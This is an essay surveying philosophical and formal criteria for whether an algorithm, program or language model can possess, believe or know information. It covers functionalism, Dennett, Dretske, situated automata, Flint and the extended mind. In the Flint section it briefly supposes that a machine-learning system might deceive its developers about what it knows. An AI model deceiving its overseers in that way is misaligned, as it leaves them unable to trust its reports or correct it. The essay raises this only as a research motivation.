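# Can an Algorithm Possess Information? Functionalist and Extended-Mind Criteria for Knowing

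## The question and the ideas it rests on

Whether an algorithm can possess information is a question for the philosophy of mind, which studies thinking and believing, and for epistemology, the study of knowledge. One way to approach it is to ask which of five candidates know that the Museum of Modern Art in New York is on 53rd Street. The first is a woman called Inga, who remembers this. The second is a printed directory that lists it. The third is an encrypted copy of the directory, which nobody can read without the key. The fourth is a search program that looks up the museum's name in a copy of the directory and returns the matching line. The fifth is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has no directory inside it but continues the words "The Museum of Modern Art is on" with "53rd Street".

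Almost everyone would say that Inga does and the directory doesn't. The other cases are harder, partly because people tend to confuse three questions: whether a thing carries the information, whether it believes it, and whether it knows it.

A thing carries information about a fact when its state depends on the fact, so that an observer could in principle read the fact off the state. This condition is easy to meet, and all five cases meet it, even the encrypted file, since the key would recover the address. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that tracks in the snow carry information about passing animals, though it would be a mistake to think that the snow knows about them. The paper uses this example against the argument that language models know things because they answer many questions correctly, and therefore have beliefs, since knowing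 is a kind of believing. The first step of that argument is faulty, because people can also learn the museum's address from a directory, which doesn't know it. To possess information, a system must itself be able to draw on it, and it is far from obvious what that takes.

### Belief and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. In philosophy, the word doesn't imply faith or hesitation. People believe propositions, and a proposition is whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, a friend doubts it, and a taxi driver hopes so. So the characters "53rd Street" in a computer's memory are not yet a belief, because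 they could be in a list of known errors.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Inga, who hears about a museum exhibition, thinks for a moment, recalls the address and walks there. They take it as clear that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Her belief is occurrent while the address is at the front of her mind, and standing, or dispositional, the rest of the time. A disposition is a readiness to do something in the right circumstances, as salt is soluble even while it sits dry in the jar. People keep their beliefs while asleep, so inactivity alone doesn't show that a machine has no beliefs. But readiness to yield the address can't be sufficient for belief either, because a directory will display it to anyone who opens the right page.

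A belief does not always need a stored sentence of its own. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on indefinitely, and the brain is unlikely to keep an entry for each. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people hold most of these beliefs implicitly, because they could quickly derive them from something they do store. How quickly is a matter of degree, so implicit belief has no sharp boundary. The same entry describes a chess program whose many separate strategies almost always bring its queen out early, although no line of the program contains that instruction. Searching a machine for a stored item may therefore miss something present in its behavior.

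Knowledge is more than true belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin, feels certain for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right. His belief is true, but a lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge. On the traditional analysis, a person knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Hardly any epistemologists now think these conditions are sufficient. Epistemologists also disagree about whether justification depends on the believer's evidence or on, say, the reliability of the process that produced the belief.

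The belief condition has also had critics. In 1966 Colin Radford described a quiz contestant, Albert, who correctly gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is only guessing. Albert gets most of the other questions right, so he must have learned some history. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that someone so unsure doesn't know the date.

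Some epistemologists also recognize a weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may count all the students who answer "Vienna", whatever their grounds. Much everyday talk about what a chatbot knows seems to use the word in this sense. Even the weak sense requires a belief, though, so the directory still doesn't count as knowing anything.

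### Functionalism

The main philosophical reason for taking machine belief seriously is functionalism, the view that a mental state is what it is because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) uses the comparison of a mousetrap. Anything that traps or kills mice counts as one, whether it works by a spring or by glue. A state's functional role consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. In the rough version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is a state that tends to be caused by bodily injury and to cause wincing and a desire to be out of that state. On this account, a Martian with a silicon-based state that played the same role would be in pain.

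Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, divide the role of belief into input conditions, output conditions and internal role conditions. For example, reading a street sign or hearing from a friend caused Inga's belief that the museum is on 53rd Street. That belief and her wish to see the exhibition cause her to go there. If she also believes that 53rd Street is north of 42nd, she can conclude that the museum is too.

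The belief doesn't always lead to the same behavior. If Inga wanted to avoid museums, the same belief would keep her off 53rd Street. Behaviorists, who tried to define mental states by the behavior they dispose people to, ran into this difficulty. Hilary Putnam's early functionalism in the 1960s avoided it with a model from computing. On this view, a mind follows a table of instructions of the form "if the system is in state S1 and receives input I1, it goes into state S2 and produces output O1." Believing that it will rain is then a disposition to take an umbrella after reading the forecast *if* the system is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. The table doesn't refer to neurons, and different hardware can run it.

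So functionalism allows for machines that have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any existing machine has them. What qualifies depends on how one describes the role a mental state plays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything with that function "in a suitable system" is a memory. A printed directory would qualify without the "suitable system" condition, but it probably doesn't meet that condition, since it draws no conclusions from an address and has no desires that the address could help satisfy.

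### Algorithms, programs and trained models

People use "algorithm" in several senses. In the most general sense, according to Dean's *Algorithms and the Mathematical Foundations of Computer Science*, an algorithm is a procedure for achieving some mathematical end, such as computing the values of a function. For example, a person can find a name in an alphabetical directory by hand by opening it in the middle, checking whether the name comes before or after that point, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating with the other half. With a million entries, this takes about twenty steps. Hill (2016), in *What an Algorithm Is*, argues that an algorithm is neither its written formulation nor the process of carrying it out.

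A program expresses an algorithm in a language that a machine can execute. A running system is a physical machine executing the program, with particular data in its memory at a particular moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports Colburn's similar view that a definition of software must refer both to a language that expresses the algorithm and to the circuits that execute it.

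Strictly speaking, then, an algorithm can't possess the museum's address. The halving procedure contains no addresses and works just as well on a list of plumbers. Even if someone wrote the address into one of its steps, the procedure would still be an abstract object, and nothing that happens on 53rd Street could change its state. The serious candidates are physical systems with their data. Whether the knower would be the program, the stored data, the hardware or all of them together is a separate question.

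A trained model complicates this picture, because no programmer wrote a rule or an entry about the museum. The model consists of a fixed pattern of arithmetic operations and a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. In pre-training, the main phase of training, a procedure goes through an enormous collection of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model's probabilities come closer to how the text continues. After training on enough sentences about the museum, the model gives "53rd" a high probability where the address calls for it. The address is in the parameters in some sense, but not as an entry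 that someone could look up.

Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model. In one common method, people rate its outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a second model that scores outputs. They then adjust the original model's parameters so that its outputs score higher. Hofweber and colleagues think this stage may be what gives a model beliefs. They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant. The standard for the internal states of a model with only pre-training is how well they help to predict text. If most of the training text gave the wrong street, a state that led the model to produce the wrong street would meet this standard. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, and truth can then become a standard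 for the model's states.

This distinction is neat, but it depends on the raters, who can only reward what looks true to them. It also makes belief depend on how a state came about, so two models could use the museum's address in exactly the same ways even though only one of them believes it. A functionalist who looks only at present causes and effects would have to reject that.

### McCarthy's thermostat and Dennett's stance

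Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about far simpler machines decades earlier. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

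McCarthy's smallest example is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too hot, too cold, or about right) and one goal, to keep the room about right. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), called this a favorite among exaggerated claims for computers. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat and that the example was partly a provocation, but its simplicity shows what ascribing beliefs involves.

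McCarthy also proposed rules for ascribing beliefs to machines. B(s, p) means that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. Since anyone could define B however they liked, he proposed judging whole assignments of belief. In a good assignment, the beliefs include obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly with new information, are as consistent as possible, and, together with the machine's goals, explain its behavior. If two assignments explain equally much, the one with fewer beliefs is better. Stones don't change or do anything, so they are assigned no beliefs.

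By that rule the directory should get none either, yet McCarthy suggested elsewhere in the paper that a trip-planning program might ascribe "a passive form of knowledge" to books. He also wanted to say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because this could help whoever comes to fix it. The description may well be useful to the repairer, but that is a weak reason to think the thermostat possesses anything, since it can no longer act on its state.

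Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tied belief to prediction. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics (the physical stance) or by assuming that it will work as designed (the design stance), as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For example, one might predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it knows it would then lose a rook. For Dennett, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts.

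An obvious worry is that the strategy works on everything. A lectern stays where it is, just as it would if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replied that the strategy adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit. The same reply rules out the directory and the encrypted file.

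Another objection, which Dennett took from Robert Nozick, is that belief would then depend on who is predicting. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would have no use for the intentional stance. Dennett answered that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors through countless different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and a description of the particles wouldn't show what these have in common.

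Dennett thought that a thermostat's states are barely about temperature, because the same mechanism would regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to one. As the thermostat gains ways of seeing and hearing, some facts about geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, there are fewer and fewer other settings in which it would work. He saw "no magic moment" on the way from a thermostat to a person, only very large differences of degree.

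Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on strongly dispositional theories, or in a borrowed sense, and that language models challenge this assumption. Their point is plausible because the design stance is enough to predict the search program, which returns whatever line matches, but helps much less with a language model. Knowing how the model works rarely tells anyone which street it will name. Assuming that it believes the museum is on 53rd Street may predict its answer better.

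But we can predict a system's answers while knowing little about how it produces them. A program that stores no addresses and telephones an operator whenever someone asks for one would be, judged by its answers, as predictable a believer as a program with the address in memory. A language model might also give the right street for one wording of a question and the wrong street for another. Dennett accepted that there may be no fact about exactly what people believe when they contradict or deceive themselves, and he treated these cases as degenerate. Such cases could be normal in a machine whose answers change with the wording.

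To decide whether a system possesses a particular fact, we have to ask what role the fact plays in the system, including whether the system can retrieve it when it is relevant and then acts on it. Clark and Chalmers proposed conditions of this kind in their example of Otto, a man who relies on a notebook for information that another person, Inga, remembers.

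## Why carrying information is not yet possessing it

All five candidates in the museum example carry the address. Philosophers and computer scientists have defined carrying information in several exact ways, and some hoped to explain knowledge in the same terms. If that worked, whether a machine knows something would depend only on how its states vary with the world.

### Dretske's theory

The American philosopher Fred Dretske made the best-known attempt in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. His definition, as *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* quotes it, concerns a signal r, a thing s and a property F. The signal carries the information that s is F when

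P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows. Suppose a sign on 54th Street reads "No museum on this street". For a visitor who knows that the museum is on either 53rd or 54th, the sign carries the information that it is on 53rd. The sign does not carry that information for a visitor who knows only that the museum is somewhere in Manhattan.

Dretske required a probability of exactly 1 because he wanted information to survive copying. If one signal carries the information that a second has occurred, and the second carries the information that s is F, then the first should also carry the information that s is F. A lower threshold doesn't allow this, because errors can accumulate. If ten clerks pass on a yes-or-no message and each copies it correctly 90 percent of the time, the last copy will match the original only about 55 percent of the time, barely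 better than chance.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called Dretske's requirement a mistake, though not one that was fatal to his general plan. The objection has some force, since almost every instrument and newspaper can be wrong. The requirement matters a good deal for language models, whose parameters depend on the museum only through what people have written about it. If a misprint had spread through the training text, the model would probably have picked it up. Unless we can set that possibility aside, the model's "53rd Street" doesn't carry the information that the museum is there, by Dretske's standard, even though the answer is right.

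On Dretske's view, as Jaeger (2004) states it, a person knows that s is F if and only if they believe it and the information that s is F causes or causally sustains the belief. The word "sustains" covers someone who began with a hunch and then saw the evidence. William felt certain that his coin would land tails, but he didn't know it, because no information caused his belief.

In a harder case, Barney drives through a county containing one real barn and nine barn facades that look just like it from the road. He happens to look at the real one and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true and reasonable, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* calculates that, given what Barney sees, the probability that he is facing a real barn is 1/10, so his belief does not rest on the information that there is a barn. If he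 already knew which nine were facades, this knowledge would rule them out and he would know that he was facing a barn. Epistemologists call the general difficulty the Gettier problem: a justified true belief can be right by luck. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) describes Dretske's theory as a promised solution to this problem.

The theory is less helpful for machines, because it includes belief in the definition of knowledge. Dretske's own summary, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), describes perceptual knowledge as an internal state that depends on information and has a matching content. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is also an internal state that depends on information. The thermometer's link to the world may be more reliable than Barney's, so something other than that link must distinguish its state from Barney's when he does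 know.

### Measuring information in bits

Dretske adapted his ideas from the mathematical theory of communication, which doesn't require certainty and measures information by degrees. Its basic quantity is entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, which a single yes-or-no question would settle. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. The mutual information between two things, X and Y, is the amount by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X:

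I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Take a sensor in a garden that reads either "wet" or "dry". The ground is wet half the time, and the sensor is right 90 percent of the time in both conditions. Before anyone looks at it, the uncertainty about the ground is 1 bit. A reading of "wet" raises the probability of wet ground to 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

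A reading of "dry" also leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so a sensor that is right nine times out of ten provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of mutual information. A perfect sensor would provide 1 bit, and a sensor that reads "wet" or "dry" at random would provide none.

Now suppose an electrician connects the display backwards, so that it is wrong 90 percent of the time. The mutual information is still 0.531 bits, because anyone who knows about the mistake can read the display in reverse. But a sprinkler that turns on whenever the display reads "dry" will now mostly water ground that is already wet. Whether the information helps the garden therefore depends on how the sensor is connected to everything else.

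Mutual information also does not measure how hard it is to extract a fact. Suppose someone encrypts a long directory with a 128-bit key. An observer with unlimited time could try every key and look for the one that yields sensible addresses, so the encrypted file lacks at most 128 bits of the information in the directory. By this measure, the file is almost as informative as the printed page, even though trying all the keys would in practice take vastly longer than the age of the universe. The exception is a random key as long as the directory itself, in which case the encrypted file alone has no mutual information with the directory, and only the file and key together do.

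### Machines that track their surroundings

In the 1980s, AI researchers needed a definition of knowledge for robots that had to react quickly. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, describes the usual view at the time, that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or sentences that logically imply it. Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, looks at how a machine's states correlate with those of its environment and doesn't require stored sentences.

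A machine in state v knows p if p is true in every situation in which the machine could be in state v, given the laws of nature and the way the machine works. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, put this in terms of sets. A state's information is the set of all world-and-time pairs at which the machine is in that state, and the machine has the information that p if this set lies within the set of pairs at which p is true.

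The survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* reproduces Kaelbling's example of a circuit that monitors wet ground. The designer specifies that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. A compiler then translates this specification into a circuit whose output bit is on only if the ground is wet. All the logical reasoning happens before anyone switches the robot on. The finished circuit contains no sentence about rain and can respond within a fixed time.

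On this definition, the garden sensor never knows the ground is wet, because it sometimes reads "wet" when the ground is dry. Rosenschein also developed a probabilistic version with Michal Irani, but weakening the requirement makes it harder to combine parts. If one part of a machine guarantees p and another guarantees q, the two together guarantee both. Probabilities don't combine this way, because something very likely given the state of one part may be very unlikely given the states of the others.

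In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) apply the same definition to systems of many communicating processes. They say that this notion of knowledge is external. The designer uses it to reason about the system, and a process "cannot answer questions based on its knowledge" in this sense. This makes the definition much less useful for finding out what the machine itself possesses.

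### Logical omniscience

Users of the definition also knew from the start that it implies a machine knows every logical consequence of everything it knows. Suppose a machine in state v knows p, and q follows logically from p. Then p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state v. Since q is true wherever p is, q is also true in all those situations, so the machine knows q. The machine also knows every mathematical truth, whatever state it is in, because mathematical truths hold in every possible situation.

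Logicians call this problem logical omniscience. *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems* (Seel, 1991) illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem, on which people fail to give the answers that the definition would lead us to expect. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, but by this definition every thermostat and every stone knew it all along.

The result is just as bad for ordinary facts. Suppose a computer holds the encrypted directory, and the file could have come only from an accurate directory listing the museum on 53rd Street. Then the museum is on 53rd Street in every possible situation in which the computer holds that file, so on this account the computer knows the address, whether or not it has the key. But the encrypted directory was supposed to be a clear case of information that a system carries but cannot use.

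Under Dretske's definition, no signal can carry the information that a theorem is true, because the theorem has a probability of 1 before any signal arrives. The situated-automata definition has the opposite problem, since it implies that every machine already has the information that every theorem is true. Neither definition allows for finding out that a theorem is true, which usually takes calculation and often needs no new evidence about the world.

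Defenders of the situated-automata approach were not much troubled by logical omniscience. Rosenschein and Kaelbling accept that infinitely many formulas follow from a single finite state, but see no problem because the machine doesn't have to represent them separately. Seel argues that a robot which merely reacts to its surroundings satisfies the logic of knowledge without using it. An observer may draw long chains of conclusions about the robot, but nobody expects the robot to state them. On this view, logical omniscience is a worry about performance, so it doesn't arise for a machine that was never meant to reason. Seel expects readers to find this a cheat and agrees that the real problem concerns people.

 

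The reply successfully defends the engineering, but it abandons the claim that the machine itself knows anything. If "the robot knows that the ground is wet" means only that a designer could conclude this from the robot's state, then the robot carries the information, which nobody disputed.

Other researchers tried to change the logic to fit fallible thinkers. Most of the attempts Seel describes separate explicit beliefs, which a person actually holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from them. Hector Levesque allowed some situations to leave questions open and others to contain contradictions, so believing p and "if p then q" no longer guaranteed believing q. Moshe Vardi objected that Levesque's agents were still perfect reasoners, only in a weaker logic, and that people don't reason perfectly in that logic either. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern gave each agent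 a set of formulas that it is aware of. They also proposed dividing an agent's beliefs into separate contexts, so someone might believe p in one and "if p then q" in another without ever putting the two together.

Separate contexts are a plausible model of how people miss things. But listing the formulas an agent is aware of only records the limits of its knowledge, and explaining those limits requires an account of how the agent works. Later repairs account for the computation needed to produce an answer. Rosenschein and Kaelbling touch on this in their own work when they discuss what it takes for one part of a machine to re-represent information held in another, for example by turning a record of Fred's minimum age into a bit that is on if he can vote. A circuit can always do this in a fixed time, but in the worst case the number of components it needs grows exponentially. So information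 present in one part of a machine may be unavailable to the rest of it.

### Flint's four definitions

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) asked what it means for knowledge to accumulate in a region of a closed physical system, such as a shipping container full of animals and computers. Machine learning produces systems whose inner workings their developers don't understand, and developers can't rely on asking a system what it knows if it might deceive them. Flint wanted to be able to tell, for example, whether a robot vacuum cleaner had built up a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. Flint tried four definitions of the accumulation of knowledge and rejected them all.

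Resemblance is the simplest criterion for knowledge, but it fails for computer files. Under this criterion, a region contains knowledge if it looks like the world outside it, as a chart looks like a coastline. When someone stores the chart as a file, the pattern of charges in memory looks nothing like a coast, though the file may be more accurate than the paper chart.

Mutual information solves that problem because it doesn't depend on what code the file uses. One could put an object in many places in the container, let a computer with a camera find it each time, and check whether the computer's final state varies with the object's position. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case and disturbs its atoms, so the state of the case varies with the object's position too. On a larger scale, light from the Earth leaves traces in an orbiting rock, giving it an enormous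 amount of mutual information with human affairs, even though the rock knows nothing about them.

Some readers replied that these traces are fragile, since shifting a few atoms would destroy the rock's record but not a chart. They added that the traces are mostly noise unless one knows exactly what else has hit the rock. This is a fair point, and Flint's next definition uses a similar idea. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. Computer memory has such a layer, because engineers can predict what a program will do from the ones and zeros without tracking individual electrons. Flint suggested that knowledge is mutual information between the states of such a layer and the world, which excludes the traces in the rock.

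This definition doesn't exclude a camera that records constantly and does nothing else. The camera would gain more knowledge than a person who forgets most of what they see but understands how things work. If a computer replaced its recordings with a compact and useful model of its surroundings, its knowledge could not increase, because processing data can't add information about the world that the data lacked. Yet working out such a model is one of the main ways of coming to know something, so the definition runs into the same difficulty here as it did with theorems.

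The remaining proposal ties knowledge to effective action. Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* tests it on go-karts. One kart uses a camera to work out the shape of the next turn and plans for it. Suppose we freeze the world just as this kart enters a right turn and replace the turn with a left one. The kart will do worse than if it had approached a left turn normally, because it has already prepared to go right. Flint uses the size of this loss to measure what the kart had learned about the track. A cruder kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself, so the swap makes no difference to it. Adding a data recorder to the crude kart doesn't change this, even if the recorder stores far more about the track than the planning kart ever uses.

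The test gives the right answer about the recorder, but it can detect only information that matters to the task. A kart that also had the museum's address would score no higher. In Flint's own counterexample, a ship's crew draw an accurate chart of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone has used the chart. No action ever depended on it, yet it seems strange to say that no knowledge was accumulating on board.

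Flint ended without a definition. One reader argued that mutual information was already the right one, and that even the orbiting rock has knowledge, provided we describe it in enough physical detail. Another suggested keeping mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge and building richer kinds on top of it. For instance, information would be accessible relative to a goal if having it made the object better at achieving that goal. Flint liked the idea but pointed out that it requires defining a goal in physical terms, which may be no easier.

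Building on mutual information seems sensible. A system can hardly know where the museum is if its state doesn't vary at all with the museum's location, and mutual information measures that dependence exactly. But if we call the rock's traces knowledge, we still have to explain how the rock differs from the planning kart. Counting bits won't explain it, since the rock may have more of them than the kart.

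A commenter on the go-kart essay gets closer, pointing out that the sunken chart and the data recorder are more alike than Flint's verdicts suggest. Both contain accurate information that nothing ever uses, but they differ in how much work it would take to steer by them. The commenter therefore proposes defining knowledge relative to an agent. A chart holds knowledge of the coast for a helmsman to the extent that he can adjust his course to the coast by looking at the chart instead of the shore itself. Ten thousand hours of video from passing ships would hold less knowledge for him, because he couldn't steer by it until he had watched it and worked out the shape of the shore.

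This also resolves the shipwreck case. The crew could have steered by their chart, which is enough for them to have had the information, just as Inga would still have known the museum's address if the exhibition had closed and she had stayed at home. But only the crew had that access, not the chart. Similarly, an engineer who plugs a cable into the crude go-kart can learn the shape of the track from its recorder, but the go-kart will possess that information only if its own steering can use the recording.

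## The argument from Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers argue that a written record can be part of what a person believes, just as a memory can. This is the part of the extended mind thesis that concerns belief. It is a stronger claim than that people can use external records to guide their actions, as a helmsman uses a chart to steer.

### Tetris and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes together into a solid wall. To judge whether a shape fits a gap, a player can imagine it turned around or press a button that turns it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's calculation that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 with the button, including about 200 to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether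 it fits a gap, as well as to line it up for a gap they have already chosen.

Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier. Someone who pours cement into a hole in a dam, by contrast, wants the physical change for its own sake.

Suppose a future player has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the console does. Clark's *Memento's Revenge* adds a Martian born with the same machinery in its head. Almost everyone would agree that the Martian rotates the shape mentally, and it would be odd to treat the implant differently just because a surgeon put it there. But the console performs the same computation. The obvious remaining difference is where the computation happens, and the dispute is about whether that matters.

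Clark and Chalmers generalize this into what Clark later called the parity principle. A part of the world is part of a cognitive process, such as remembering, recognizing or calculating, if we would readily count what it does as part of that process were it to happen in the head. The principle requires only that we ignore location when we judge a case. It doesn't imply that what happens outside the head usually resembles what happens inside.

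The Tetris example is weaker than it looks. Sam Coleman, in *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends*, points out that imagining a turning shape is a conscious experience, whereas a games console would not be thinking even if it were running inside someone's skull. Coleman repairs the example by comparing the console to an inner screen that causes the player's experience of the game but is not itself that experience. It is then less obvious that the inner screen is part of the mind. The example also concerns a process rather than a belief, and the player can't use the button when the console is off.

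### Inga, Otto and Twin Otto

Otto has Alzheimer's disease and takes a notebook with him everywhere. When he learns something new he writes it down, and when he needs an old piece of information he looks it up. Like Inga, he hears about the exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art and decides to go. He opens the notebook, finds "53rd Street" and walks there. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

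1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it.
2. Her stored information was a belief because of its explanatory role: together with her wish to see the exhibition, it explains why she walked to 53rd Street.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook has the same role in explaining what Otto does.
4. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

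Premise 2 is the functionalist one, since it defines belief by its role. *The What And Where Of Mental States* notes that people tend to think the whole case for the extended mind requires functionalism. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), Chalmers says he thinks a very weak version of functionalism is enough. On this version, if a state plays the same causal role as a mental state, we should presume it is mental too, unless someone can point to a relevant difference other than location. One can accept this and still deny, as Chalmers does, that functionalism is true of conscious experience.

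Clark and Chalmers defend premise 3 by appealing to simplicity, because "in an explanation, simplicity is power." We could explain Otto's walk by his wish to see the exhibition, his belief that the museum is at the address in his notebook, and the fact that this address is on 53rd Street. But Otto uses the notebook all the time, so we would have to mention it in explaining almost everything he does. Clark and Chalmers think this is as pointless as adding Inga's beliefs about her memory to every explanation of what she does.

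Clark and Chalmers then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward but who wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Otto's illness makes this easier to imagine, since neither man needs to remember what he wrote. Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto to 51st. If their beliefs explain their walks, the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are the same. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that the content of a thought can depend on a person's surroundings. For instance, "water" would mean something else on a planet with a different liquid in its rivers. But Putnam's twins behave identically, unlike Otto and Twin Otto.

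The conclusion requires the notebook to be part of Otto's belief and not just one of its causes. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, illustrate the difference with a game of chess. The board and pieces are parts of the game, but the pizza the players eat is only a causal influence on it, even if it gives them the energy to move the pieces. Some critics accuse defenders of the extended mind of mistakenly treating everything closely connected to a mind as part of it. Adams and Maher reply that the argument also compares the notebook's connections to the rest of Otto with those of a memory, which is already accepted as part of a mind.

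The argument attributes the belief to Otto, not to his notebook. Clark agrees that a notebook on its own is not a cognitive system, and adds that a single neuron isn't one either. The argument therefore doesn't support the idea that the printed directory knows where the museum is. For a machine, it suggests checking whether a stored item plays the part in the machine's activity that the notebook entry plays in Otto's.

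Clark and Chalmers also admit that some people may use the word "belief" in a way that excludes Otto. They answer that we *ought* to use it in a way that includes him, because the wider notion is more unified and explains more. Their conclusion is therefore partly a proposal about how to classify things, and its merits depend on how much the new classification explains.

### The four conditions

Otto's case raises questions about many others. In the novel *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, villagers who are losing their memories hang labels on everything. Do they believe what the labels tell them? Does someone who carries an address book believe everything in it? Clark and Chalmers doubt that all such questions have definite answers, but they list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

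- Constancy: when the information in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- Accessibility: the information is directly available to him without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: when he retrieves something from the notebook, he accepts it automatically.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

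Constancy is about Otto's habits, while accessibility is about how easily he can get the information. A man who kept a notebook in his pocket for years but never thought of opening it would have access without constancy. Clark and Chalmers remark that constancy may seem to involve a history of use, but we can also understand it as a present disposition to consult the notebook. The difference would matter for a newly built machine, which has no habits yet but may already have the disposition.

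Clark and Chalmers doubt whether past endorsement is necessary. People may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously accepting them. Clark's later summary in *Memento's Revenge* omits this condition and keeps the other three.

None of the conditions has to be met perfectly. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, doesn't take it into the shower, and might have it stolen. Inga's memory is not always available either, since she can't consult it while she is asleep and a surgeon might interfere with her brain. For Clark and Chalmers, the test is whether the information is easily available in most situations where it would be useful. They would also say that Lucy, a friend of Inga's whose memory is unusually slow, believes what she can still easily recall.

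The less a case resembles Otto's, the less clearly the word "belief" applies. If someone sometimes answers "I don't know" without checking their address book, it is less clear that they believe what is in it. In intermediate cases, there may be no fact about whether a person has a belief, or the answer may depend on the standards that matter in the conversation. Clark and Chalmers don't think this casts doubt on central cases like Otto's.

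They even allow that one person can hold another's beliefs. Their example is the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and had his wife, who rarely forgot them, recognize people for him in crowded hotel lobbies. But Clark thinks other people generally don't qualify, because we don't automatically accept what they tell us. He excludes mobile access to Google for the same reason. He also excludes a book in his home library.

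Clark and Chalmers offered the four conditions as a description of what makes one case clear, not as a definition, so a system that lacks one of them might still have beliefs. Nor did they show that anything meeting all four must have beliefs, whatever the rest of it is like. The conditions describe Otto's relation to his notebook, and Otto already has desires, reasons about what to do and understands what he reads. A search program may have constant and easy access to its directory, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the program to endorse an address.

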